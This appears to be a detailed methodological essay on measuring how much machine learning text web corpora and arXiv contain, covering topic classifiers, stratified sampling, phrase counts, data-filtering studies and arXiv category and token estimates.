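Hojel and colleagues compared their labels with those of two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, on 2,017 random documents. They measured agreement with a version of kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Qwen scored 0.88 on the first digit, 0.81 on the first two digits and 0.64 on all three. On a separate set of science and technology documents, which are closer to machine learning, it scored 0.60 on all three digits. The small model did about as well as Qwen.

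The query above depends on a fourth digit, where agreement is probably even lower, although AI may be easier to recognise than many subjects at that level. The scoring is also lenient, because each labeller could give two codes and any overlap counted as agreement. If one model labels a page "AI and statistics" and another labels it "statistics and economics", they count as agreeing, but only the first model adds the page to the AI count.

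People may not do better than language models. Six people labelled 1,150 documents for subject, format, reasoning and education level. Agreement between pairs of people, measured by kappa and averaged over the four kinds of label, ranged from 0.38 to 0.54, and every person agreed more with the language models than with the other people. Hojel and colleagues take this as a reason to use models as the reference. This is a reasonable basis for choosing a labeller, but it doesn't show that the models are right, because models trained on similar text could make the same mistakes.

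WebOrganizer's broader topics are easier to assign. Its small classifier agreed with the 405-billion-parameter model on 93.5% of the test pages. The large model chose the same option only 98% of the time when the options were reordered, so Wettig and colleagues estimate that the small classifier adds an error of 4.4% to 5.1% across topics and formats. The topic test covered only the 86% of pages on which the large model was at least 75% confident, so the error on the remaining pages must be higher.

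An error of 4% to 5% is probably larger than the whole machine learning share, but only mistakes that move pages into or out of machine learning affect that share. If 4.5% of pages went to the wrong topic and the mistakes were spread evenly over 24 topics, each topic would wrongly gain about 0.2% of the corpus. That is a minor problem for Science & Technology, at 4.1%, but it would be well over a third of the real total for a machine learning topic with a true share of 0.5%. Real mistakes wouldn't be spread evenly, since statistics and programming are much easier to confuse with machine learning than cookery is. Correcting for this requires a sample that people have checked by hand, which belongs with direct measurement.

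Cruder classifiers can make much larger errors. For comparison, Hojel and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier to find mathematics. It flagged 3.8% of documents at one threshold and 47.9% at a lower one. The subject code flagged only 0.5%, but still found 98% of the pages from 42 mathematics websites that they had checked. If the code is roughly right, the simple classifier overestimated the share of mathematics by a factor of about 8 at the first threshold and about 96 at the second.

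### Using the labels to narrow the search

Wettig and colleagues also grouped the pages without predefined topics. They had a model turn each page into a list of numbers representing its content, then used k-means clustering, a standard method, to group pages with similar lists. The clusters lined up with subjects much more than with formats, whether there were 24 clusters or 576. With 576, the average cluster has about 350 million tokens, or 0.17% of the corpus, so machine learning might well have one or more clusters of its own. But the clusters have no names, so somebody would have to read pages from each one to find the relevant ones, and a cluster could easily mix deep learning with ordinary statistics.

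The existing topic labels can save even more work. In the earlier labelling example, a person had to read about 40,000 random pages to collect 200 machine learning documents. If all 200 fell within WebOrganizer's three candidate topics, and those topics made up 9% of pages as well as tokens, reading about 3,600 pages from those topics would be enough. A smaller sample from the other 21 topics would then show how much machine learning content lies outside the three. Health, Literature and Education & Jobs are the best topics to check first.

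## Measuring the web share directly with samples and classifiers

Topic labels show where machine learning text could be, but measuring how much there is requires a direct count. Tice and colleagues made one such count for text about AI in general, flagging 9.30% of their pretraining data, which came from DCLM.

### How the 9.30% came about

Tice and colleagues wanted to remove nearly every negative portrayal of AI and were willing to lose a lot of other text. Their blocklist has 685 terms. It flags any document that contains one of 221 terms, including "OpenAI", "RLHF" and "transformer". It also flags any document that contains both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "dangerous", however far apart they are. It would therefore flag a page about electrical transformers, or a review of a robot vacuum cleaner that calls stairs dangerous.

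Most of the flagged documents contained such a pair of words. General AI terms were the second most common reason for flagging. One flagged document was a podcast transcript that advertised a networking course and speculated about war with another intelligent species.

To check the list, the researchers labelled 529 documents by hand, mostly articles about AI safety and DCLM pages containing science fiction terms. The researchers wanted the list to catch all 230 documents about misaligned AI or hostile non-human minds while flagging less than 10% of the training data, so the 9.30% partly reflects a limit they set in advance. The 529 documents were also not a random sample of the web, so they can't be used to estimate how often the list flags ordinary pages.

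It isn't clear whether the figure counts documents or tokens. The filtered data had 453.5 billion unique tokens out of 500 billion, a loss of exactly 9.3%. But for a second, smaller dataset, the token counts imply a loss of 6.8%, not the reported 7.88%.

Someone could turn the 9.30% into a useful estimate in a few days by reading 500 randomly chosen flagged documents. If, hypothetically, 60 of them were about machine learning, flagged machine learning documents would make up 12% of 9.30%, or 1.1% of the corpus, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.9% to 1.4%. A second sample, from the unflagged documents, would show how much machine learning content the list had missed.

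### The procedure

A full measurement has seven steps:

1. Choose one version of one corpus, and record its crawl dates, text extractor, filters and method of removing duplicates.
2. Draw a random sample. To estimate a token share, pick random token positions and take the passage of a few hundred tokens around each one. Long documents then get the weight they have in training.
3. Have people or a strong language model label the passages as research-level, applied, general AI talk or none of these, and mark the doubtful ones.
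4. Train a cheap classifier on the labels. The random sample will contain few machine learning passages, so add some from elsewhere.
5. Run the classifier on a much larger random sample.
6. Correct the flagged share for the classifier's mistakes, using labelled passages that played no part in its training.
7. Report the estimate with an interval, once with the doubtful passages and once without.

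The first three steps already give a usable estimate, and the classifier only reduces the number of labels needed. It doesn't have to run on the whole corpus. If it flags about 1.4% of passages, a run over ten million passages gives the flagged share to within about 0.007 percentage points, which is far smaller than the other errors.

### Why a good classifier can give a bad total

Suppose that 0.5% of passages are about machine learning, and that the classifier has the same error rates as in the earlier filtering example, a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It will flag:

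(0.5% × 90%) + (99.5% × 1%) = 0.45% + 0.995% = 1.445%

That is nearly three times the true share, because there are 199 ordinary passages for every one about machine learning.

If the error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true share p:

p = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

Here that is (1.445% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 0.5%. The trouble is that nobody knows the error rates exactly. The next table keeps the flagged share at 1.445% and changes what the analyst believes about the classifier:

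| Assumed false positive rate | Assumed recall | Corrected share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0% | 90% | 0.50% |
| 0.8% | 90% | 0.72% |
| 1.2% | 90% | 0.28% |
| 1.5% | 90% | −0.06% |
| 1.0% | 80% | 0.56% |
| 1.0% | 100% | 0.45% |

An error of ten points in the recall barely changes the corrected share, but an error of 0.2 points in the false positive rate changes it by almost half. With 10,000 labelled passages that are not about machine learning, the 95% interval for the false positive rate is about ±0.2 points, so even after that much labelling, an analyst should expect results like those in the table's second and third rows. Estimating the corrected share to within 0.1 points would take about 48,000 such passages.

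A stricter threshold reduces the number needed. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 70%, about 8,000 would be enough. But the classifier would then miss 30% of the machine learning text, so its recall would also need careful measurement. This is difficult because the easiest test passages to collect are obvious ones, such as excerpts from papers, and a classifier will find a larger share of those than of the machine learning text on ordinary web pages.

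### How many labels an estimate needs

For a plain random sample with no classifier, the number of labels needed for a 95% interval of p ± E is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E²

With p at 0.5% and E at 0.1 percentage points, n is about 19,000. The correction formula needed 48,000, so using a classifier carelessly can be worse than not using one.

A sample of 19,000 passages would contain about 95 machine learning passages, and the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on that count. For any rare class, an interval of ±20% of the class's share requires about 95 examples in the sample. If research-level content made up only 0.1% of the corpus, an interval of ±0.02 percentage points would require about 96,000 labeled passages.

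Stratified sampling is a much better way to use the classifier. The analyst divides the corpus into flagged and unflagged passages, labels a random sample from each, and adds the results in proportion:

p = (flagged share × fraction of flagged passages about machine learning) + (unflagged share × fraction of unflagged passages about machine learning)

In the example, 31% of the flagged passages are about machine learning, as are 0.05% of the unflagged ones. These make up 0.45% and 0.05% of all passages, for a total of 0.5%. The formula doesn't include the false positive rate because the labels on the flagged passages measure false positives directly. In theory, labeling roughly 740 flagged passages and 2,460 unflagged ones, about 3,200 in total, gives the same margin of ±0.1 percentage points as labeling 19,000 random passages.

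I would not trust that figure in practice, because a sample of 2,460 unflagged passages would typically contain only one or two about machine learning, and more than a quarter of such samples would contain none. In that case, missed text could still make up as much as 0.12% of the corpus. A safer split is 1,000 flagged and 4,000 unflagged passages, which gives about ±0.08 points with roughly a quarter of the labels that a plain sample needs. Dividing the unflagged passages further, by classifier score or WebOrganizer topic, would focus more of the reading on groups where missed text is likely.

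These calculations assume that the labels are right, but even a strong language model makes mistakes. If it wrongly labelled 0.5% of ordinary passages as machine learning, a sample of 19,000 would contain about 95 false hits as well as the 95 real ones, and the estimate would double. A person can reread all 190 in a day or two. Finding the passages that the model missed is harder, but the table above suggests that moderate errors in recall distort the estimate less.

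### Counting phrases instead

Phrase counting needs no labels. What's In My Big Data, a toolkit from the Allen Institute for AI, counts and searches text across whole corpora. Infini-gram, a search engine for training data, can count any phrase in trillions of tokens in a fraction of a second. It keeps an index of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of "gradient descent" are therefore next to each other in the index, so the engine only has to find the first and the last to count them.

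A raw count of this kind is a number of occurrences, and a page that repeats "neural network" forty times adds forty. Turning occurrences into a share requires a rate from known machine learning text:

share = occurrences in the corpus ÷ (occurrences per token of machine learning text × tokens in the corpus)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "gradient descent" occurs 40 times per million tokens of machine learning text and 200,000 times in a corpus of a trillion tokens. The corpus would then contain about 5 billion tokens of machine learning text, or 0.5%. If the true rate were 20 per million, the estimate would be 1.0%, and if it were 80, it would be 0.25%. The rate surely differs that much between a textbook chapter on optimisation and a guide to running a chatbot, and nobody knows the mixture of the two on the web. Phrases also have other meanings and can become less common over time.

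So I would use a phrase counter to support a classifier, not to produce the estimate. It can find rare kinds of machine learning text to train the classifier on, such as pages that mention "layer normalization", and count the copies of a popular tutorial in a corpus. It also works well for comparing two corpora with a similar mixture of machine learning text, because an error in the rate affects both in the same way.

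### A blocklist and a classifier for biology

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* combined the two methods to find text related to biological weapons. It targeted "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology that is harmless in itself but close to the dangerous kind. The team started from 15,231 papers that experts had selected. Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical keywords from each paper and checked whether each keyword pointed to biological risk on its own. The team kept 6,178 keywords that were much more typical of these papers than of general biology.

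Any document with at least two of the terms then went to a small classifier that the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the roughly 410 million documents in the pretraining set, and 0.94% remained flagged after the classifier was applied with a threshold of 0.5. In a second training set, with more scientific text, the share fell from 9.36% to 2.02% at the same threshold, but only to 4.96% at a threshold of 0.0105. A published "share removed" can therefore depend heavily on the classifier's threshold.

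A false positive rate measured on a test set can be far too high for the web. On the larger of the two test sets in the accuracy test, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. Given the sizes of the test groups, its false positive rate was about 69% (derived). The rate on the web cannot be that high, because the blocklist flagged only 8.42% of all documents. Using 69% in the correction formula would give a share of about −209%.

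The rate is so high because of how the team chose the test documents. Many were general biology papers, which naturally contain biological terms. Others were web pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so any harmless page among them counted as a false positive.

Those flagged web pages do allow a much better estimate. Llama judged about 75,000 of them, and the published counts show that it labelled 8,538 of 74,865 as proxy documents, or 11.4%. Multiplying this by the flagged share and dividing by the recall gives:

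8.42% × 11.4% ÷ 98% = 0.98%

About 1% of the documents in this web corpus probably contained the target material (derived), very close to the 0.94% that the classifier flagged at a threshold of 0.5. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the team trained the classifier on most of the same labels. The estimate also assumes that Llama judged a random selection of the flagged pages. The recall figure comes largely from scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, so the blocklist may well miss more on ordinary web pages, in which case 1% is too low.

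The same design would suit machine learning. The seed papers could come from arXiv, with statistics and signal processing papers as the close negatives. The false positives would be different. COVID-19 was a common cause of them for the biology filter, which removed a report on oil prices and an article about a cancelled basketball tournament. For machine learning, they would probably come from press releases that mention a neural network once.

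The classifier processes long documents in chunks, and the team flagged a whole document if any chunk passed the threshold. Long documents have more chances to be flagged by mistake, so this rule would inflate an estimate of the token share. Each chunk should count separately instead.

Filtering all the data took about a day and a half on 80 high-end GPUs, and the whole filtering effort used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. An estimate would need only a small fraction of that computation because it can use a sample.

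### Six classifiers and a synthetic test

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effort at Anthropic to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It compares six methods. The one that needed the least compute searched for a list of names. Another, fastText, used words and pairs of words. Two used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions on what counts as harmful, and a fifth used a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. The sixth trained or prompted a model on harmful text and flagged documents that this model predicted much better than an ordinary model did.

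The researchers had no labelled documents, so they generated them with Claude. Claude answered ordinary science questions for the harmless documents, and a version without the usual refusals answered questions about dangerous topics for the harmful ones. The better of the two instructed classifiers had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.96 out of 1. The small fine-tuned model scored 0.94, and the researchers ran it over the whole corpus because Sonnet would have cost too much.

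Chen and colleagues then had the instructed classifier check what the small model had flagged. Results on the synthetic test suggested this would help, but the model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on questions about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that real documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones, or that brief instructions don't capture a subtle definition of harm. This is a good reason to test classifiers for machine learning text only on real pages, rather than on examples written by a model.

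A high F1 score can also hide the rare-class problem. A classifier with a recall of 94% and a false positive rate of 6% has an F1 of 0.94 on a test set that is half positive. If the positive class made up 0.5% of the web and the error rates stayed the same, the classifier would flag 6.4% of all text, only 7% of the flagged text would actually be positive, and the F1 would fall to about 0.14. The false positive rate on the web would probably be lower, since most web pages look nothing like a chemistry answer, but measuring how much lower requires a random sample.

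Chen and colleagues also read some of the flagged documents and found that they matched the intended content. This checks the classifier's precision, but not how much it missed. They don't report what share of documents the filter removed. They chose its threshold by its effect on trained models. The filter cut the models' accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. That is a sensible way to choose a filter, but the best threshold for filtering may not give an accurate total.

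### Labelling tokens

The filters above label whole documents or large chunks, which can distort a token count. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford looked for medical text in web pages that had passed the FineWeb-Edu filter. Their document classifier labelled 18% of the documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. If those documents were of average length, counting them whole would give a medical share of 18%, although their medical tokens made up only 9% of the corpus.

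Counting documents also causes an error in the other direction, because it leaves out the medical text in documents that the classifier did not label as medical. Only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens, and 37% were more than one-tenth medical, about twice as many as the classifier had labelled. The two errors partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

Rathi and Radford labelled the training tokens with a sparse autoencoder rather than by hand. This tool breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject. They found 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if at least two of them were unusually active. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activity, so that all of "insert the catheter" would count, not only "catheter". They trained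 a much smaller classifier on these labels. It had an F1 of 0.89 on web documents, compared with 0.94 for the document classifier, although the two scores measure different tasks.

Measuring machine learning text probably doesn't require the autoencoder. When Rathi and Radford gave every token the label that Claude had assigned to its sentence or document, the resulting classifier was only slightly worse. An analyst could have a strong model label sentences, then train a token classifier on those labels. Even if the main estimate still counts passages, the classifier would help check how much of each flagged passage is about machine learning.

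Medicine is easier to measure in one respect, because it is common. A classifier that gets a tenth of its labels wrong is tolerable when the class makes up a tenth or more of the text, but would be useless for a class that makes up 0.5% without the stratified correction.

### Duplicates, languages and text extraction

The sample must come from the same version of the dataset that the developer trains on. Otherwise, even perfect labels give the wrong answer. Versions often differ because of duplicates. A tutorial should count five times in the estimate if the training run keeps five copies, since the model trains on it five times, but only once if the run removes the duplicates. EleutherAI, for instance, used a deduplicated edition of DCLM, and its mix of topics may differ a little from the original's.

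Filtered training sets can contain extra repeats. Tice and colleagues replaced the flagged documents by resampling from the ones they had kept, so their 500 billion filtered tokens included only 453.5 billion unique ones.

Copies also make an interval narrower than it should be. If ten of the 95 hits in a sample are the same page, they count as one finding, and the analyst should treat them as a group when calculating the interval. Copies can also inflate a classifier's test score if the same page appears in both the training and test sets. EleutherAI avoided a similar problem by keeping all rewritten versions of a paper in the same set.

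DCLM is an English corpus, so a share measured on it does not describe a multilingual one. With hypothetical machine learning shares of 0.5% in English text and 0.2% in everything else, a corpus that was half English would have a share of 0.35%. A classifier trained on English may also misclassify text in other languages. EleutherAI suspected that translation exercises caused some of its false positives, because its classifier was trained only on English. The safest approach is to treat each major language as a separate stratum with its own labels.

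The choice of text extractor, the program that turns a web page's code into plain text, is easier to overlook. An extractor has to separate the content from menus, adverts and footers. DCLM uses Resiliparse and FineWeb uses Trafilatura, and the two can treat the parts that matter in technical pages differently, such as code samples, tables and formulas.

If a tutorial has 900 tokens of explanation and 600 tokens of code, an extractor that drops the code removes 40% of the tutorial's contribution to the token share. The rest of the page may also be lost, because developers usually apply their filters after extraction. A short tutorial can fall below a minimum length once its code is removed, and a quality filter can reject a page as gibberish if its code has lost its line breaks. Recipes and news reports are much less likely to be lost in these ways, so the losses disproportionately affect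 technical subjects.

To measure the effect, an analyst could take a few thousand raw pages known to be about machine learning, run both extractors and the same filters on them, and compare how many pages and tokens survive. Doing the same with a random set of pages would show whether machine learning loses more than the rest of the web. For example, if two pipelines each keep 50% of all tokens from the same crawl, but the first keeps 60% of the machine learning tokens and the second keeps 40%, the first will have a machine learning share one and a half times as high.

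## Counting machine learning papers and tokens in arXiv

Authors sort their arXiv papers by subject, so a first estimate doesn't need a classifier. The count depends mainly on the choice of categories and on counting each paper only once. arXiv had 153 categories in eight subject areas, according to its *Annual Report 2023*.

### Which categories hold machine learning

Every paper has one primary category for its main subject, and authors can cross-list it in any others that fit. A category's code starts with its archive, so cs.LG is the machine learning category of the computer science archive. The descriptions below condense arXiv's *Category Taxonomy*, and the last column shows how an estimate could use each category.

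| Category | What it covers | Use in the count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cs.LG | All machine learning research, and applications of it | Narrow set |
| stat.ML | Machine learning with a statistical or theoretical basis | Narrow set |
| cs.NE | Neural networks, but also genetic algorithms and artificial life | Narrow set |
| cs.CL | Language processing | Added in the wide set |
| cs.CV | Computer vision, image processing and pattern recognition | Added in the wide set |
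| cs.AI | AI apart from vision, language, robotics, machine learning and multiagent systems | Added in the wide set |
| cs.RO | Robotics | Edge |
| eess.SP | Signal processing, including machine learning for signals | Edge |
| q-bio | Quantitative biology | Edge |

A paper in one of the edge categories counts only if its authors also list it in one of the six above. This differs from CSET's definition of AI, which includes robotics and multiagent systems but leaves out stat.ML and cs.NE.

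The description of cs.AI excludes machine learning, but authors often add the category to papers about language models, so leaving it out would lose some relevant work. A good compromise is to include cs.AI but report separately the papers listed there and in none of the other five categories.

### Why category totals can't be added

arXiv's *Authors and titles for recent submissions* (2025) lists a paper on preference optimization, a way of training models on people's choices between answers. Its primary category is cs.LG, and it is cross-listed to cs.AI and cs.CL. Adding up the totals for those three categories counts this paper three times.

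By the end of 2020, arXiv's metadata covered about 1.8 million papers with 2.9 million category labels, an average of 1.64 per paper (derived). Of these papers, 43% had more than one label.

*Human behavior in image-based Road Health Inspection Systems despite the emerging AutoML*, a 2022 paper, includes a table that lists 108,709 arXiv papers for cs.LG, 74,677 for cs.CV, 46,390 for cs.AI and 35,122 for cs.CL. These counts must include cross-lists, because the table's ten categories add up to 397,778, while only 326,765 arXiv papers had a primary category in any of the about forty computer science categories at the end of 2021.

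Totals for recent years have the same problem. MoClaw, a software vendor's blog, gives both 114,888 and 147,565 as the total number of papers in cs.LG, cs.AI and cs.CL in 2025. The larger number exceeds the number of papers whose primary category was in computer science that year, so it probably includes many papers more than once. arXiv's own *Submissions by Category since 2022* charts each category separately, which is useful for following cs.LG but doesn't give a count of unique papers across several categories.

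arXiv's yearly totals for a whole archive avoid the problem. *Article statistics for 2025* gives 136,823 papers with a primary category in computer science and 15,395 cross-listed from other archives. A paper in five computer science categories still counts once, so the sum, 152,218, is a count of unique papers.

Adding the statistics archive's total to the computer science total would be a mistake, because many of the papers cross-listed to statistics are probably cs.LG papers that also list stat.ML, and the computer science total already includes those. Cross-lists are more common in statistics than in computer science. By early April, *Article statistics for 2026* (2026) had 2,448 statistics papers and 1,289 cross-lists, or 53 cross-lists for every 100 papers. The first four months in *Article statistics for 2024* work out to 71 per 100. In computer science, the 2025 figure was 11 per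 100.

Category aliases can also inflate cross-list counts. Numerical analysis is one category with two codes, math.NA and cs.NA, and control engineering likewise has eess.SY and cs.SY. A mathematician's paper on solving equations numerically can therefore look like a cross-list to computer science. The 15,395 cross-lists probably include many such papers, so the count is a poor measure of how much machine learning other fields are doing.

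### The share of papers in 2025 and in the whole archive

arXiv received 284,486 submissions in 2025, according to Cornell Tech figures quoted by worldcube. Computer science was the primary subject of 48% of them, and 54% had at least one computer science label (both derived). The 54% is close to a ceiling for the machine learning share, since relatively few papers on machine learning have no computer science label at all.

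arXiv's totals for whole archives don't separate machine learning from the rest of computer science, so the next step relies on rougher evidence. For the narrow set, two comparisons give a plausible range:

- **Low:** The 108,709 papers in cs.LG equal 33% of the papers with a primary category in computer science at the end of 2021. The same ratio in 2025 would give about 46,000 papers.
- **High:** arXiv listed 1,540 papers under cs.LG in the week to 30 May 2025. Computer science as a whole averaged about 3,270 papers a week that month, cross-lists included, so cs.LG had about 47% of them. Over the full year, that would be about 72,000 papers.

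The second figure is probably too high. The week came shortly after the NeurIPS submission deadline, when many authors post their papers, and it may have been busier than the average week in May. Annual totals extrapolated from short periods are generally unreliable. Multiplying the computer science count for January 2025 by twelve gives a total that is 26% too low, while multiplying the October count by twelve gives one that is 20% too high.

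Neither figure includes a separate count for stat.ML or cs.NE, because most of their papers are probably in cs.LG too. The possible error is small, since the whole statistics archive received only 2,380 papers in the first three months of 2026.

For the wide set, the four large categories in the 2022 table add up to 264,898. The number of unique papers must be between 108,709, the size of cs.LG alone, and that total. Assuming papers appear in 1.5 of the four categories on average, there are about 177,000 unique papers, 1.62 times as many as in cs.LG. Applying this ratio to the narrow range gives 74,000–116,000 papers for 2025. Averages between 1.3 and 1.7 would widen the range to 65,000–134,000.

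The stock also needs interpolation. *Monthly Submissions* (2026) shows 2,983,243 articles available on 12 March 2026. Subtracting about 60,000 for the first ten weeks of 2026 leaves 2.92 million at the end of 2025. For computer science, the estimate starts from the 326,765 papers at the end of 2021, adds the measured total for 2025, and assumes steady percentage growth in between. The estimates for the two sets start from the 2022 table, treated as a count for the end of 2021, and add the same proportions of later papers as in the 2025 estimates.

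| Group | Added in 2025 | Share of 2025 papers | Stock at the end of 2025 | Share of the stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of arXiv | 284,486 (measured) | 100% | 2.92 million (derived) | 100% |
| Computer science as primary subject | 136,823 (measured) | 48% | 740,000 (derived) | 25% |
| Narrow set | 46,000–72,000 (illustrative) | 16–25% | 250,000–330,000 (illustrative) | 8–11% |
| Wide set | 74,000–116,000 (illustrative) | 26–41% | 400,000–530,000 (illustrative) | 14–18% |

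About a third of the papers posted in 2025 are in the wide set, compared with about a sixth of all papers in the archive.

An exact count would be better than these ranges, and it is easy to get. arXiv publishes the metadata of all its papers as one file, with a record per line. This short Python program counts the unique papers from 2025 in each set:

```python
import json

NARROW = {"cs.LG", "stat.ML", "cs.NE"}
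WIDE = NARROW | {"cs.CL", "cs.CV", "cs.AI"}

seen = set()
total = narrow = wide = 0
with open("arxiv-metadata-oai-snapshot.json") as f:
    for line in f:
        paper = json.loads(line)
        if paper["id"] in seen:
            continue
        seen.add(paper["id"])
        if " 2025 " not in paper["versions"][0]["created"]:
            continue
        labels = set(paper["categories"].split())
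        total += 1
        narrow += bool(labels & NARROW)
        wide += bool(labels & WIDE)

print(total, narrow / total, wide / total)
```

The program checks for repeated identifiers because an older copy of the file contained a few papers twice. It dates each paper by its first version because the `update_date` field would put a 2019 paper in 2025 if its metadata changed that year. Removing the two lines that test for 2025 gives the total for all years.

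### From papers to tokens

The conversion multiplies three numbers:

machine learning tokens = machine learning papers × tokens per average arXiv paper × (length of machine learning papers ÷ length of all papers)

Open corpora with an arXiv portion give a rough idea of the average number of tokens per paper. The Pile, a corpus that EleutherAI released in 2020, has about 56 GiB of arXiv text, at roughly 47 KiB per paper. Typesetting code has many symbols, so it tends to have fewer bytes per token than ordinary prose. At three to four bytes per token, the average paper would have 12,000 to 16,000 tokens. RedPajama, an open corpus from 2023, has about 28 billion arXiv tokens. Assuming they come from 1.5 to 2 million papers, the average is 14,000 to 19,000.

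The two corpora agree fairly well, and much of the remaining difference could come from cleaning. One pipeline may keep bibliographies, commented-out notes and the commands that draw figures, while another removes them. Token counts also depend on the developer's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent, openly licensed corpus with 370 GB of academic papers, about 5% of its total size. At four bytes per token, that is roughly 90 billion tokens (derived). But the figure combines arXiv with two other collections of papers, so it can't be used to calculate the average number of tokens per arXiv paper.

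The relative length of machine learning papers is harder to estimate. Conferences usually limit the main text to eight or ten pages, but authors often add long appendices with proofs, prompts and extra experiments, and arXiv usually gets the full version. The preference optimization paper mentioned earlier has 41 pages. Mathematicians write long papers too, while physicists write many short letters. A range of 0.8 to 1.3 times the arXiv average seems reasonable, but it is a guess.

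Measuring the ratio would take an afternoon. It would involve drawing 1,000 random papers from the wide set and 1,000 from all of arXiv, cleaning and tokenizing them the same way, and comparing the average token counts per paper. If the standard deviation of paper lengths is about as large as the mean, the ratio would have a margin of about ±9%, much narrower than that of the guess.

This calculation covers the wide set at the end of 2025. All the inputs are illustrative, although the ranges for papers and tokens come from the estimates above.

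| Step | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers in the wide set | 400,000 | 465,000 | 530,000 |
| Tokens per average arXiv paper | 12,000 | 15,000 | 19,000 |
| Relative length of machine learning papers | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Machine learning tokens | 3.8 billion | 7.0 billion | 13.1 billion |

The true total is probably closer to the middle of the range than to either end, because all three inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction for it to reach an end. For papers from 2025 alone, the same method gives a central estimate of 1.4 billion tokens and a range of 0.7 to 2.9 billion.

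Machine learning's share of arXiv tokens depends only on its share of papers and the relative length of those papers. The share is 16%, with a range of 11% to 24%. Because the average number of tokens per paper cancels out, an analyst who only needs the share can ignore most of the differences between cleaning pipelines.

Seven billion tokens is small compared with a modern corpus. If machine learning made up only 0.5% of DCLM-Baseline, the filtered web dataset discussed earlier, that dataset would contain 19 billion tokens of machine learning text. The web could easily contain more machine learning text than arXiv, although arXiv's is far more concentrated and technical.

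### What the categories miss and wrongly include

The wide set contains papers that aren't about machine learning. arXiv puts theorem proving, expert systems, planning and the representation of knowledge as logical rules under cs.AI, and image processing of any kind under cs.CV. The narrow set also contains such papers. *Authors and titles for January 2026* (2026) lists "Cost Optimization in Production Line Using Genetic Algorithm" with cs.NE as its primary category and a cross-list to cs.LG. Judging by its title, the paper is about running a factory, so the labelling rule from earlier would put it outside all three classes.

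Counting by category also misses some machine learning papers. A physicist who trains a network to find particle collisions may list the paper only under high-energy physics, and a paper on reading scans with machine learning may appear only under medical physics. Other papers may be listed under engineering categories, since some of arXiv's descriptions of these mention machine learning topics. The description for audio and speech processing mentions deep learning, and the one for control engineering mentions reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Most of the missed papers are applied ML, so they matter little to a developer who wants to limit AI research ability.

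Some omissions matter a lot more. Research on splitting a training run across thousands of chips can go under cs.DC (distributed computing), and a design for a chip that runs neural networks fits cs.AR (hardware architecture). Both are research-level ML content, but even the wide set leaves them out if they aren't also listed under cs.LG.

The next table shows how the errors could add up for 2025, using illustrative rates and 95,000 papers as the size of the wide set.

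| Papers from 2025 | Number | Assumed part about machine learning | Machine learning papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide set | 95,000 | 85–95% | 81,000–90,000 |
| Other papers with a computer science label | 57,000 | 10–20% | 6,000–11,000 |
| Papers with no computer science label | 132,000 | 2–5% | 3,000–7,000 |
| Total | 284,000 | | 89,000–108,000 |

At these rates, the errors roughly cancel, so the wide set gives a decent estimate of the total. A developer who filtered arXiv by these categories would still delete thousands of papers on logic and factory scheduling and miss thousands on machine learning.

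Measuring the rates instead of assuming them would require reading the titles and abstracts of perhaps 500 papers from each group. If 10% of the papers sampled from the second group were about machine learning, the margin of error would be about ±2.6 percentage points, or 1,500 papers. The readers could also separate research-level from applied work, which the categories don't distinguish.

### Cut-off dates and licences

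The estimates above describe arXiv at the end of 2025, but a corpus contains only the papers collected by its cut-off date. Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, told the physics foundation FQxI that arXiv had 2 million articles in 2022 and would pass 3 million in 2026. A third of the archive was therefore added over about four years, and machine learning makes up an unusually large share of those papers.

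By the same illustrative method, the wide set grew from about 9% of the archive at the end of 2021 to 16% at the end of 2025. At 15,000 tokens per paper, it grew from 2.7 billion tokens to 7 billion, so a developer who reuses an old arXiv dataset could have less than half as much machine learning text as one who downloads the papers again. If a corpus has a known cut-off date, the analyst should stop the metadata count at that date.

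Filtering by licence can change the share just as much. Authors choose a licence when they post a paper, and some licences don't allow others to reuse and modify the text. Kandpal and colleagues kept the full text only of arXiv papers with open licences, excluding licences that forbid commercial use or modified versions. They included the abstracts of all papers, because arXiv releases its metadata, including abstracts, into the public domain.

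arXiv limits abstracts to 1,920 characters, or about 480 tokens, so the abstract of a 15,000-token paper contains at most about 3% of its text. When Kandpal and colleagues collected their data, arXiv had 2.4 million papers, whose abstracts would total at most about 1.2 billion tokens (derived).

How the licence filter affects the machine learning share depends on who chooses open licences. Suppose machine learning makes up 16% of the papers before filtering. If 40% of machine learning papers and 20% of all others have open licences, its share of the full texts rises to 28%. With the two rates swapped, the share falls to 9%. (These rates are invented.)

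Requiring an explicit open licence may raise the machine learning share, because it would remove old papers, which are much less likely to be about machine learning. Only 58 of the first 1,000 papers in arXiv's metadata file, which date from 2007, have a recorded licence, so the filter would remove almost all of them. Adding one condition on the metadata's licence field to the program above would measure this effect.

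### Other collections of papers

arXiv is not the only source of scientific papers in pretraining data. The Common Pile also uses peS2o, a collection of text extracted from open-access scientific PDFs, and articles from PubMed Central, a US government archive of medical research. PubMed Central probably contains a fair amount of applied ML content, such as studies of automated diagnosis, but little about how to design or train large models.

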